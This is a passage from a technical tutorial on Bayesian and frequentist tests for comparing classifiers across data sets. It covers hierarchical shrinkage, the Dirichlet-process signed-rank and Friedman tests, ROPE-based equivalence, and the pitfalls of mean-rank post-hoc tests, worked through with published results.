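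To check how much this choice matters, Corani and colleagues compared their prior with the fixed Gamma distribution with a mean of 20. The probability that hidden naive Bayes (hnb) is practically better than the decision tree j48 was 0.87 with the flexible prior and 0.95 with the fixed one. For hnb and j48gr, the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.95. They conclude that the true differences do not follow a Student distribution exactly, since otherwise the two versions would agree. The flexible prior generally fitted the data better, but a verdict near the 0.95 threshold can still depend on the prior for tail weight, and few analysts have an opinion about what that prior should be.

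### Shrinkage

The model estimates all the μᵢ together, so each data set affects the estimates for the others. If the population were normal with known mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the estimate for a data set with average x̄ᵢ and standard error eᵢ would be

w·x̄ᵢ + (1 − w)·μ₀, with w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + eᵢ²).

This pulls every average towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage. Noisy averages move furthest. Suppose that the true differences between nbc and aode have a mean of −2 points and a standard deviation of 3 points, which is roughly what the averages suggest:

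| Data set | Average | Standard error | w | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *squash-unstored* | −5.6 | 5.7 | 0.22 | −2.8 |
| *hepatitis* | −0.212 | 0.106 | 0.999 | −0.214 |

The result on *squash-unstored* is so noisy that the other data sets provide most of the estimate, while the one on *hepatitis* hardly changes.

Corani and colleagues prove that shrinkage also reduces the average squared error when the cross-validation results are correlated. The expected squared error of a plain average is eᵢ², and shrinkage multiplies it by w, which is less than one. The proof requires only the population's mean and variance, so it does not depend on the Student assumption. The error falls on average over many data sets, but shrinkage can make the estimate worse on a data set where aode's true lead is unusually large.

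The proof treats μ₀ and σ₀ as known. Corani and colleagues argue that the model recovers both from the data, but their formula for σ₀ uses the spread of the shrunken estimates, which is smaller than the spread of the true differences. Their simulations are therefore better evidence that shrinkage works when the analyst must also estimate μ₀ and σ₀.

In the first simulation, the true differences clustered around two values, 0.5 and 2 points, a shape that no Student distribution can match. Corani and colleagues compared two artificial classifiers on 5, 10 or 50 data sets, using ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation on each data set, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The mean squared error of the plain averages was 0.00036, or a typical error of 1.9 points. Shrinkage reduced it to 0.00017 with 5 data sets, 0.00014 with 10 and 0.00012, or a typical error of 1.1 points, with 50.

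These conditions favour shrinkage, because the true differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.76 points, much less than the noise. Using the overall average as the estimate for all 50 data sets would have reduced the error even further, to about 0.00006. Shrinkage helps much less when data sets differ a lot and the individual results are precise. With the figures assumed above, it would lower the expected squared error on *anneal* by only 3%.

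A second simulation used more realistic differences. Corani and colleagues generated classification problems from three standard formulas, varying the number of examples, the amount of noise and the number of irrelevant features, which gave 54 settings. They compared linear discriminant analysis with a classification tree, and measured the true difference in each setting by training both on 500 fresh samples. Linear discriminant analysis was ahead by more than a point in 65% of the settings and by 2 points on average.

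They then ran 200 experiments, each with cross-validation results from 36 of the settings. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by about 60% on average. The hierarchical model gave linear discriminant analysis a probability above 0.95 of being practically better in 27.5% of the experiments, and the signed-rank test rejected its null hypothesis in 28%. The wrong population shape therefore reduced power only slightly here, even though the hierarchical model tests for a practical difference and the signed-rank test only for a non-zero one. However, the simulation covers only one pair of classifiers.

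### Predicting the next data set

The posterior has no simple formula, so Corani and colleagues sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves step by step through the possible values of the unknowns and visits the more probable ones more often. They use the samples to predict the difference on a data set that nobody has tried yet:

1. Take one sampled set of values for μ₀, σ₀ and ν, which defines a Student distribution for the next data set's true difference.
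2. Calculate how much of this distribution lies below, inside and above the ROPE.
3. Record which of the three areas is the largest.
4. Repeat this for 4,000 samples and report how often each area came first.

In Corani and colleagues' illustration, the ROPE has areas of 0.90, 0.67 and 0 in three samples. It is the region with the largest area in two of the three, so the procedure would give a probability of 0.67 for equivalence. But the probability that the next difference will be negligible is the average area inside the ROPE, which is 0.52. The DP tests have the same two layers of probability.

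Corani and colleagues compare this prediction to the one from the Bayesian sign test, which also concerns a single new data set.

### The disagreement over aode and j48

Benavoli and colleagues applied the hierarchical model and the DP signed-rank test to the same cross-validation results from 54 data sets. Each cell in the table lists the probabilities that the first classifier is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the second is practically better.

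| Comparison | DP signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| nbc, aode | 0.000, 0.103, 0.897 | 0.00, 0.28, 0.72 |
| aode, hnb | 0.001, 0.956, 0.042 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| aode, j48 | 0.911, 0.026, 0.063 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.03 |
| hnb, j48 | 0.966, 0.015, 0.019 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 |
| hnb, j48gr | 0.955, 0.020, 0.025 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 |
| j48, j48gr | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

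(The tutorial's text says that the hierarchical model favours aode over nbc in almost 100% of cases, but its table gives 0.72.)

The DP test and the hierarchical model disagree most over aode and j48. A practical advantage for aode is very probable under the DP test, while equivalence is slightly more probable under the hierarchical model. The results for aode and j48gr differ in the same way. Benavoli and colleagues consider the two methods to be in substantial agreement otherwise, but under the 0.95 rule, hnb is practically better than both decision trees according to the DP test, while the hierarchical model leads to no decision in either case.

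Benavoli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noisy cross-validation results. If some of aode's large leads over j48 come from noisy data sets, the hierarchical model pulls them towards the centre, possibly into the ROPE, while the DP test uses them unadjusted. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in two other ways. The Student distribution is symmetric, while the DP can fit skewed differences. The DP signed-rank test also averages the differences from two data sets, which gives large leads more influence.

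For nbc and aode, this averaging alone changed the leading outcome. A sign test of aode against j48 would show how much of the gap averaging explains for that pair, but the tutorial does not report one.

The gap also looks larger because both methods summarise the posterior by counting how often each outcome is the most probable. When two outcomes are nearly equally probable, a small change can reverse the count. The two models may therefore describe the differences between aode and j48 fairly similarly, even though one gives 0.91 and the other 0.46.

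The disagreement also shows the limits of checking a result by varying the prior. The probability for aode stayed close to 0.9 wherever the DP test's pseudo-observation was placed, but the hierarchical model gives 0.46. Varying the prior accounts for ignorance about the base distribution. It doesn't account for doubts about whether to model measurement error or which question to ask.

If only one of the two can be installed, aode is the one to use under either analysis, because both give a low probability that j48 is practically better. Neither analysis meets the 0.95 threshold for a decision, however, and anyone publishing the claim that aode is practically better needs to explain why 0.91 is more credible than 0.46.

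### Three minutes or less than a second

Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it uses all the available information. For 54 data sets with 100 results each, it takes about three minutes on a standard computer, whereas the DP test takes less than a second. Half an hour of computing is reasonable for a publication with ten comparisons, but three hundred comparisons would take 15 hours. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the DP test for procedures that run hundreds of tests, such as feature selection or a race that eliminates weak algorithms one by one.

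Besides taking more computing time, the hierarchical model needs the result for every fold, while the DP test needs only the averages that papers usually publish. The hierarchical model also assumes that the population has a particular shape, a Student distribution. The fold results help most when the standard errors are large compared with the differences between data sets, or when some data sets are much noisier than others. If every average is precise, allowing for its error changes little, and the Student assumption may do more harm than the DP test does by ignoring noise.

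Corani and colleagues suggest replacing the Student distribution with a nonparametric one, which would combine the strengths of both methods. They leave this to future research and describe it as non-trivial.

### A comparison of multimodal models

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, December 2025) used the hierarchical model to test a claim about the whole field of multimodal learning. Multimodal models combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as X-rays and laboratory results, and researchers have proposed increasingly complex ways of doing so. The study reimplemented 19 of these methods and tested them on nine data sets with up to 23 modalities. Its simple baseline converts each modality into a single vector and feeds the vectors to a standard transformer, a common type of neural network.

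The analysis used five-fold cross-validation, so ρ was 0.2, and a ROPE of one point. It kept the original model's priors for μ₀ and σ₀. The prior for ν was a Gamma distribution shifted up by one, with parameters that allow prior means from 11 to about 200, compared with 3 to 100 in the original. This prior puts more weight on thinner tails, so extreme data sets can have more influence.

One method, LMF, did no better than chance on the data set with 23 modalities and trailed the baseline there by 30 points. Its average deficit over the nine data sets is 6.0 points and its median deficit is 2.8. The model estimates the mean deficit in the population of data sets at 4.9 points, closer to the average than to the median, so the Student distribution only partly reduced the influence of the extreme result.

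The main comparison with the baseline gave the following results for three of the methods:

| Method | Method practically better | Equivalent | Baseline practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Mamba | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| MMPareto | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| DGL | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Among the complex methods, Coupled Mamba had the highest probability of beating the baseline, at 0.30. The baseline was not clearly better than using only the best single modality. It had a 0.53 probability of being practically better and a 0.41 probability of being practically worse.

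Rheude and colleagues checked the analysis more thoroughly than most users of these tests do. Four separate sampling runs agreed closely for each comparison. Raising ρ to 0.25 changed the reported probabilities by at most 0.053, and lowering the limits on the standard deviations changed them by at most 0.024. The model also gave almost no probability to impossible differences of more than 100 points. In the tails of the posterior, however, 16,000 draws contained only as much information as 108 independent ones in the worst case, so the ends of some credible intervals may be imprecise.

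The width of the ROPE mattered much more. The probability that Coupled Mamba is practically better than the baseline was 0.64 with a margin of half a point, 0.30 with one point and 0.04 with two. The probability of equivalence rose from 0.28 to 0.67 and then 0.95. The estimated mean advantage was 0.6 points in all three cases, with a 95% credible interval from −0.6 to 2.1.

These results support Rheude and colleagues' conclusion that complexity brought no reliable gain. They do not fully support the stronger statement that complex methods were "at best practically equivalent" to the baseline. With the one-point ROPE, no method's probability of equivalence came close to 0.95, and Coupled Mamba could still be two points better than the baseline.

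The nine data sets also do not fit the assumption of a common population well. Rheude and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve on four of them and by accuracy on the other five, so the model treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other. Several are closely related, including two versions of a Chinese collection of emotional video clips and two sets of hospital records from the same database. The hierarchical model accounts for the noise within each data set, but it treats related data sets as independent draws, which can make its conclusions about the next data set too confident.

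## What the Bayesian tests say when a significance test finds nothing

A p-value above 0.05 can occur when two algorithms are practically equivalent, when one is probably better but the evidence falls short, or when there is too little information to tell. *Time for a Change* argues that Bayesian tests can distinguish these situations, and *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* suggests that they can help researchers whose significance tests find no difference. Bayesian tests can do both, but confidence intervals, equivalence tests and one-sided p-values provide much of the same information.

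### Similar p-values with different posteriors

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the problem with two data sets, *audiology* (p = 0.622) and *breast-cancer* (p = 0.598), on which the correlated t-test finds no significant difference between nbc and aode. The table adds three more data sets from the same comparison. The differences are nbc's accuracy minus aode's, in percentage points. The last three columns are calculated from the published means and p-values, using the matching prior and a ROPE of one point.

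| Data set | Mean | p-value | 95% interval | aode practically better | Equivalent | nbc practically better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *yeast* | −0.20 | 0.576 | −0.9 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| *audiology* | −0.26 | 0.622 | −1.3 to 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| *breast-cancer* | 0.47 | 0.598 | −1.3 to 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| *contact-lenses* | 2.00 | 0.643 | −6.5 to 10.5 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
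| *grub-damage* | 4.36 | 0.090 | −0.7 to 9.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The first four p-values are nearly the same, but the algorithms count as equivalent under the 0.95 rule only on *yeast*. On *contact-lenses*, the estimate is so imprecise that any of the three outcomes remains possible. On *grub-damage*, nbc is probably better, but the probability is too low for a decision.

The result for *Audiology* comes close to equivalence. Benavoli and colleagues point out that practically all of its differences lie within one point of zero. Each fold contains only 22 or 23 examples, so one more error lowers accuracy by more than four points, and a difference of less than one point must be an exact tie. The standard deviation implies that roughly one fold in eight was not a tie. Those folds make the mean uncertain enough to keep the probability of equivalence from rising above 0.91.

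An undecided result can still show that one algorithm is probably not worse than the other. On *breast-cancer*, the probability that aode is practically better than nbc is only 0.05, so nbc is very probably equivalent or better. In one example from the scmamp tutorial, algorithm C may be better than D or equal to it, but it is almost certainly not worse. That may be enough for someone who wants to replace a slow algorithm with a faster one.

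The confidence intervals in the table distinguish the same cases, and a reader who sees the interval for *contact-lenses* is unlikely to mistake p = 0.643 for evidence of equality. The posterior has the advantage here of giving a probability for each of the three outcomes.

### The 540 comparisons on single data sets

Benavoli and colleagues repeated this analysis for all ten pairs of five classifiers on 54 data sets, which makes 540 comparisons. The other three classifiers are again hnb and the decision trees j48 and j48gr.

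| Result of the correlated t-test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |

The Bayesian test thus found the algorithms practically equivalent in 22% of the non-significant comparisons and was inconclusive in the rest. It could find a practical difference in a non-significant comparison on a very noisy data set, because the 0.95 rule corresponds to a one-sided test, but the ROPE makes this rare.

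The 22% depends heavily on one pair, the nearly identical trees j48 and j48gr, which account for 40 of the 74 verdicts of equivalence. For the other nine pairs, the rate is 34 out of 291, or 12%. For nbc and hnb, it is zero out of 30. A researcher comparing two algorithms that are not nearly identical on one data set can therefore expect most non-significant results to remain undecided.

Benavoli and colleagues also count 222 decisions for the Bayesian test and 199 for the significance test. This comparison leaves out equivalence tests. With the matching prior, the posterior probability on each side of the ROPE equals the p-value of one of the two one-sided tests in TOST. If the ROPE contains more than 95% of the posterior, each side must contain less than 5%, so TOST also finds equivalence. It would have found all 80 equivalences in the table, and possibly more, since it allows up to 5%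 on each side rather than 5% in total. (An exact tie on every fold is a degenerate case for both methods.)

The 142 practical differences also have an exact frequentist counterpart, a one-sided test of whether the difference exceeds one point. An analyst who ran the ordinary t-test and TOST together would have reached some conclusion in at least 273 of the 540 comparisons. The gain over the usual practice comes from testing against a margin rather than from using Bayes' rule.

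These counts also can't show which method is more often correct, because nobody knows the true differences on real data sets.

### Seven non-significant pairs across data sets

Across all 54 data sets, the signed-rank test is not significant for seven of the ten pairs. The table compares its p-values with the output of the DP signed-rank test, which used a ROPE of one point, a prior strength of 0.5 and a pseudo-observation at zero. The last column is one minus half the two-sided p-value. That half is the one-sided p-value for the classifier that is ahead, so the column is roughly what a posterior without a ROPE would give.

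| Pair | p-value | First practically better | Equivalent | Second practically better | 1 − p/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aode, hnb | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.673 |
| nbc, j48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| nbc, j48gr | 0.394 | 0.182 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| aode, j48gr | 0.106 | 0.892 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.947 |
| hnb, j48gr | 0.084 | 0.955 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.958 |
| aode, j48 | 0.077 | 0.911 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.962 |
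| hnb, j48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.967 |

Under the 0.95 rule, three of the seven pairs are now decided and four remain undecided. Aode and hnb are practically equivalent, and hnb is practically better than both decision trees.

The most useful distinction is between the first two rows, whose p-values of 0.654 and 0.463 would both be reported as "no significant difference". Equivalence is very probable for aode and hnb, but for nbc and j48 it is almost never the most probable outcome. Nbc and j48 usually differ by more than a point, but it is uncertain which of them scores higher more often. A plot of the 54 differences would show this too.

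However, the 0.768 for j48 depends on the test. In the baycomp documentation, the signed-rank test gives 0.762 for this pair, and the sign test gives 0.602 for j48, 0.133 for equivalence and 0.265 for nbc.

### One-sided and two-sided evidence

For hnb and j48, nearly all of the Bayesian test's apparent gain over the significance test comes from comparing a directional posterior with a two-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value is 0.067, so a one-sided signed-rank test would have given 0.034, which is significant at the 5% level. The posterior probability of 0.966 is almost exactly one minus this one-sided p-value.

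In four of the six pairs that involve a decision tree, the posterior probability in favor of the leading classifier is within 0.012 of one minus half the p-value. In the other two pairs, which compare aode with the trees, the posterior probability is about 0.05 lower than that value, probably because many of aode's leads are small enough to fall inside the ROPE. A one-sided test at the 5% level would have found aode significantly better than j48 (p = 0.039), but the Bayesian test is inconclusive for this pair.

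The thresholds differ because a two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% for errors in each direction. It rejects the null hypothesis when the one-sided p-value is below 0.025, which corresponds to a posterior probability above 0.975. The Bayesian rule requires only 0.95. With a threshold of 0.975, hnb would no longer count as better than either tree, and the two methods would agree on all six pairs.

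A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results, for example because the question was whether a new algorithm beats an old one. A researcher who would have announced whichever algorithm came out ahead has two chances to make a false claim. If neither algorithm is better and the ROPE has little effect on the result, a researcher who declares a winner whenever the posterior probability for either algorithm exceeds 0.95 will do so wrongly in about 10% of comparisons.

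Wainer found the same thing in an independent analysis, which compared five classifiers on 20 data sets using both kinds of signed-rank test. In the comparison of LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, with linear discriminant analysis, the p-value was 0.47 after a correction for ten comparisons, while the Bayesian test without a ROPE gave a probability of 0.96 that LightGBM was better. The published accuracies give an uncorrected two-sided p-value of about 0.09, so the one-sided value is about 0.04, which agrees with the Bayesian result.

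### Equivalence across data sets

The conclusion that aode and hnb are equivalent is a different kind of gain, because no ordinary significance test can establish equivalence, but an equivalence test could have reached it too. In every posterior draw that counts towards equivalence, the probability that an average difference is above one point is less than one half, and so is the probability that it is below minus one point. Each of these statements therefore has a posterior probability of at least 0.956. A signed-rank version of TOST tests the same two statements, and since the Bayesian and classical tests agree closely in large samples, both of its p-values would probably be below 0.05.

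Corani and colleagues reject "running the signed-rank twice" to detect equivalence. In their example, an analyst tests a difference of +1 point and a difference of −1 point, rejects neither, and concludes that the algorithms are equivalent. They are right that this would be a mistake, but their objection does not apply to TOST, which concludes equivalence only if both one-sided tests reject their null hypotheses.

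### What a probability of 0.8 is worth

If an engineer has to choose between nbc and j48 for a task that resembles the 54 data sets, and the two cost the same to run, a probability of 0.768 in favour of j48 is a good reason to choose it, since the 0.95 rule is not meant for forced choices. If switching algorithms is expensive, the required probability is higher. If the engineer can run both on the actual task, that result will usually be more informative than an average over other data sets.

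A posterior probability of 0.8 is weak support for a published claim that one algorithm is better. If the two algorithms are equally good and the ROPE has little effect on the result, the posterior probability is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, like a one-sided p-value. It then exceeds 0.8 for one algorithm or the other in about 40% of comparisons, so a journal that accepted 0.8 as sufficient evidence would publish many false claims that one algorithm is better.

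In the earlier example, only ten of 100 new algorithms are better than the old one. If researchers report an improvement whenever its posterior probability exceeds 0.8, they can expect about 18 false findings and 9 correct ones. Two thirds of the reported improvements would be false, even though each had a posterior probability above 0.8.

The problem comes from the flat prior used to calculate the 0.8, not from Bayes' rule. That prior doesn't account for most new algorithms in this example being no better than the old one. A prior that did would give lower probabilities. Researchers rarely know how many new algorithms are better, so a strict threshold serves as a rough substitute for such a prior.

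Even if we accept the flat prior, a probability of 0.8 that one algorithm is better would often fail to repeat. In a new study of the same size, that algorithm would come out ahead about 72% of the time, and the probability that it is better would exceed 0.95 less than 30% of the time.

Corani and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from such results. They calculate the posterior odds, the posterior probability of one outcome divided by that of another, and call the evidence positive if the odds are above 3 and strong if they are above 20. For nbc and j48, their hierarchical model gives a probability of 0.80 that j48 is practically better, 0.18 that nbc is, and 0.02 that the two are practically equivalent. The odds in favor of j48 are therefore 4.4 to 1 over nbc and 40 to 1 over equivalence. They conclude that there is positive evidence that j48 is practically better, although the p-value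 is 0.46.

If two algorithms are equally good and the ROPE has little effect, one of them will have odds above 3 over the other in half of all comparisons, so "positive evidence" is a misleading label for such a common result. Corani and colleagues also describe the evidence for hnb over j48 as strong, but the odds are too low for that on their own scale. The probabilities are 0.87 for hnb and 0.10 for equivalence, which gives odds of only 8.7 between those two.

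They support the use of odds with their simulation of linear discriminant analysis and a classification tree. Linear discriminant analysis had a probability above 0.95 of being better in 27.5% of the experiments. Its odds against both other outcomes were above 20 in another 11%, and above 3 in a further 33%. The odds wrongly favoured equivalence in 2% of the experiments and never favoured the tree. This is encouraging, but linear discriminant analysis really was better, so the simulation can't show how often the odds would favour one algorithm when neither is better.

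### Error rates in simulations

Corani and colleagues simulated algorithms with no real difference. They drew the true differences on 10 to 50 data sets from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with about 80% of them inside a one-point ROPE, and repeated each experiment 500 times. The signed-rank test rejected its null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as expected. Under the hierarchical model, neither algorithm ever had a probability above 0.95 of being practically better. With 50 data sets, the model's results correctly indicated equivalence in about 70% of the experiments.

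They then moved the centre to half a point, a real but negligible difference. With 50 data sets, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 25% of the experiments, while the hierarchical model found equivalence in about 40% and never found a practical difference. When the true centre was between 1.5 and 3 points, the signed-rank test detected the difference more often than the hierarchical model, especially near the edge of the ROPE. Above two points, the two methods had similar power.

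With zero false claims in 500 experiments, the true rate is probably below 0.6% under these conditions. But the conditions suit the model, because a Cauchy distribution is a Student distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the shape the model assumes. Equivalence was also by far the most common outcome, and that is when a ROPE gives the most protection. A frequentist test with the same margin would also rarely make false claims under these conditions.

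A ROPE provides much less protection against false winners when differences are large and go in both directions, as they do for nbc and j48. If each of two algorithms wins by several points on half of all data sets, few differences fall inside the ROPE. The test then in effect compares only the two sides of the ROPE, and its rate of false winners approaches the 10% of a test without one. The simulations of Corani and colleagues do not cover this case.

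Benavoli and colleagues rely on the ROPE to limit false alarms. Wainer describes this argument as "not widely accepted" and adds that it would require a ROPE for every comparison, while Benavoli and colleagues propose one only for accuracy. His own simulations test a different Bayesian model, which counts wins. On new data sets, its probabilities that one algorithm was better were accurate between 0.7 and 0.9 but slightly too high above 0.9.

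No outside researchers appear to have published a simulation that measures the error rates of the DP signed-rank test itself. Its theory and its resemblance to Wilcoxon's test give some reassurance about large samples. The evidence on small collections of data sets, asymmetric differences and different ROPE widths comes mainly from the test's developers.

### Reporting an undecided result

A useful report gives all three probabilities, because a single figure such as "0.768 for j48" does not show how the remaining 0.232 is split between equivalence and nbc. It also needs to specify whether these are the expected probabilities of the three outcomes or the probabilities that each outcome is the most common, which are the standard output of the DP tests.

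The report should also state the name of the test, the width of the ROPE and the reason for it, the prior, and the number of data sets and how the researchers chose them. For nbc and j48, it could read:

On 54 data sets, the DP signed-rank test (ROPE ±1 point, s = 0.5, z₀ = 0) gave a probability of 0.768 that j48 is practically better, 0.228 that nbc is practically better and 0.004 that the two are equivalent. Each probability is the share of posterior draws in which that outcome was the most probable. With z₀ moved to either extreme, the probability for j48 was between 0.734 and 0.795. We do not claim that either classifier is better.

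The report should give an estimate of the difference, with an interval, alongside these probabilities, because they do not show how large a gain or loss might be. If the test gives a verdict under some priors but not others, the report should call the result indeterminate. It should also mention when different models lead to different conclusions, as they do for aode and j48.

Finally, researchers should say whether more data would help, and what kind. On *audiology*, if the mean and spread stayed the same, even infinitely many runs of cross-validation would raise the probability of equivalence only from 0.91 to 0.92. About 50% more examples might be enough to reach 0.95. On *contact-lenses*, concluding that the algorithms are equivalent would require at least seventy times as much information, even if the observed difference fell to zero.

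If the pattern of wins and losses stayed the same, the comparison of hnb and j48 would reach two-sided significance with about 62 data sets instead of 54, and the comparison of nbc and j48 would need about 385. These numbers are rough because the observed difference may be larger or smaller than the true one. Researchers who add data sets after an undecided result also need to account for having looked at the first ones.

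Sometimes the sample is too small for the test to conclude that two algorithms are equivalent. Williams compared logistic regression with a neural network at detecting whether a mouse is visible in a video. The p-value was 0.38, and the posterior probabilities were 0.326 that logistic regression is practically better, 0.660 that the two are practically equivalent, and 0.014 that the neural network is practically better. The ROPE extended a tenth of a standard deviation to either side of zero. With 176 observations, the probability of equivalence could not have exceeded about 0.81, even if the mean difference had been zero. It could have reached 0.95 only with about 390 observations or more.

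More data will not always push a probability towards 0 or 1. Williams also compared a graph neural network with a large language model on sentences that mix two languages, using 11 language pairs. The Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.366. The hierarchical model gave a probability of 0.737 that the two would be practically equivalent on the next language pair, 0.210 that the language model would be practically better and 0.053 that the graph network would be. Williams averaged these probabilities over the posterior instead of counting how often each outcome was the most probable in a draw. If the two systems are practically equivalent on about three quarters of language pairs, testing hundreds more would make the estimate of 0.737 more precise but not raise it to 0.95.

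## Comparing more than two algorithms

The tests described so far compare two algorithms at a time, so comparing every pair among five classifiers takes ten tests. These tests give no overall ranking, and each extra one adds another chance of a false claim. Methods that analyse all the algorithms together can help with both problems, but their result for any two algorithms may depend on which others are included.

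### The Friedman test and mean ranks

To compare k algorithms on n data sets with the Friedman test, the analyst ranks them on each data set, here from 1 for the worst to k for the best, and averages each algorithm's ranks. If all the algorithms are equally good, every mean rank should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic adds up the squared deviations from this value:

Q = 12n/(k(k + 1)) · Σ (R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²,

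where R̄ⱼ is the mean rank of algorithm j. Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With only two algorithms, the Friedman test is the same as the sign test.

A significant result shows that some of the algorithms differ, but not which ones. Researchers commonly follow it with a mean-ranks test, such as the Nemenyi test in Demšar's procedure. This declares algorithms A and B different if

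|R̄_A − R̄_B| ≥ z* · √(k(k + 1)/(6n)).

The critical value z* rises with the number of pairs to keep the family-wise error rate (the probability of at least one false rejection) at 5% or less. The simplest way to set z* is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs.

### Verdicts that depend on the other algorithms

The mean ranks of A and B depend on every algorithm in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show what can go wrong with an example of five algorithms on 20 data sets:

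| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data sets 1–10 | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Accuracy on data sets 11–20 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Rank on data sets 1–10 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank on data sets 11–20 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean rank | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A and B each win on ten data sets, always by 30 points, so the t-test, the sign test and the signed-rank test all give a p-value of 1 for this pair. In the full comparison, Q is 48, above the 9.5 needed for significance. The mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4, so B is significantly better than A under the mean-ranks test. The mean ranks differ because C, D and E all lie between the two when B wins, which puts B four ranks ahead, while A is only one rank ahead when it wins.

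This could easily happen in a real study. Suppose a researcher compares a new algorithm with an old one and adds three weaker variants of the new one. When the new algorithm wins, its variants also beat the old one, and when it loses, the variants rank below both. If the two main algorithms each win on 10 of 20 data sets, they are tied, but adding the variants makes the difference in their mean ranks 1.5 again, which is significant.

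The mean-ranks test can also miss a real difference between two algorithms because of the others in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 data sets on which B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, while C, D and E were far better than both. The sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, and the mean-ranks test only 4.6% of the time. With five algorithms, the mean-ranks test assumes a variance five times as large as the sign test does, because it treats all orderings of the five as equally likely. The difference would have been significant only if B had beaten A on all 20 data sets. The assumption of equally likely orderings is hard to defend, since the analyst runs the mean-ranks test only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

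Real classifiers show the same dependence. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers, including the five from the running example, on 54 data sets. Hidden naive Bayes (hnb) and naive Bayes (nbc) differed significantly when the other two classifiers in the pool were j48 and aode, but not when they were j48 and j48gr. The difference was significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four that include both. The signed-rank test gives this pair a p-value of 0.0002 whatever else is in the pool.

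Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise signed-rank or sign tests with a correction for the number of pairs. Holm's correction is a popular choice. With ten p-values, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

In *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025) tested this advice in simulations. They used the pairwise results to give each algorithm an interval of possible ranks. For example, if an algorithm is significantly worse than two of its four competitors and significantly better than one, its rank lies between 3 and 4, where 1 is best. Signed-rank tests with Holm's correction detected more differences between pairs than the Nemenyi test, and both kept the family-wise error rate below 5%. However, the simulated differences were symmetric, which suits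 the signed-rank test.

They also tried computing rank intervals with the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the test cases and ranks the algorithms again each time. When all the algorithms were equally good, this method wrongly narrowed the range of ranks for at least one of them in about 30% of simulations with five algorithms and more than 90% with ten. The Bayesian bootstrap uses very similar weights, so its rank intervals would probably be just as unreliable.

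### The Friedman test with a Dirichlet process prior

*A Bayesian nonparametric procedure for comparing algorithms* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2015) introduced a DP version of the Friedman test. Each data set contributes a list of k ranks, one for each algorithm, instead of a single difference. As in the other DP tests, each draw from the posterior puts random Dirichlet weights on the observed lists. The weighted average of the lists is one possible vector of mean ranks, and many draws approximate the posterior distribution of this vector.

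Equal performance corresponds to a single point, at which every mean rank is (k + 1)/2. The test checks whether this point lies inside the ellipsoid that contains, say, 95% of the posterior. If μ̂ is the centre of the cloud, Σ its covariance matrix and μ₀ the point of equality, the squared distance is

(μ̂ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ₀).

The ranks of the k algorithms on each data set have a fixed sum, so the analyst leaves out one redundant rank. In large samples, the analyst can compare the test statistic with a chi-squared threshold with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The classical test uses the covariance the ranks would have if all orderings were equally likely, while the DP test estimates it from the data.

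According to Benavoli and colleagues, their approach can verify the null hypothesis as well as reject it. The ellipsoid alone cannot verify it, because with few data sets the ellipsoid is large and often contains the point of equality even if the algorithms differ a lot. As with two algorithms, claiming equivalence requires a margin and a posterior that lies mostly within it.

In the second part of the procedure, the analyst makes joint statements about pairs of algorithms. Suppose that "A is better than B" and "C is better than D" each have a posterior probability of 0.97. The probability that both are true can be anything from 0.94 to 0.97, depending on how often they fail in the same posterior draws. A Bonferroni-style bound always gives the lowest value, 0.94. Each draw covers all the algorithms at once, so the analyst can find the actual probability by counting the draws in which both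 statements hold.

However, the result of a DP test of mean ranks still depends on which other algorithms are in the pool. In the example with five algorithms, the ranks are the same on all of the first ten data sets, and a second set of ranks holds on all of the other ten. Let p be the total weight of the first ten data sets, which has a Beta(10, 10) posterior in the Bayesian bootstrap. B's mean rank minus A's is then 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. The posterior probability that B has the higher mean rank is therefore 0.998, even though A and B won equally often and by equal margins. It would be 0.5 if the test compared only A and B.

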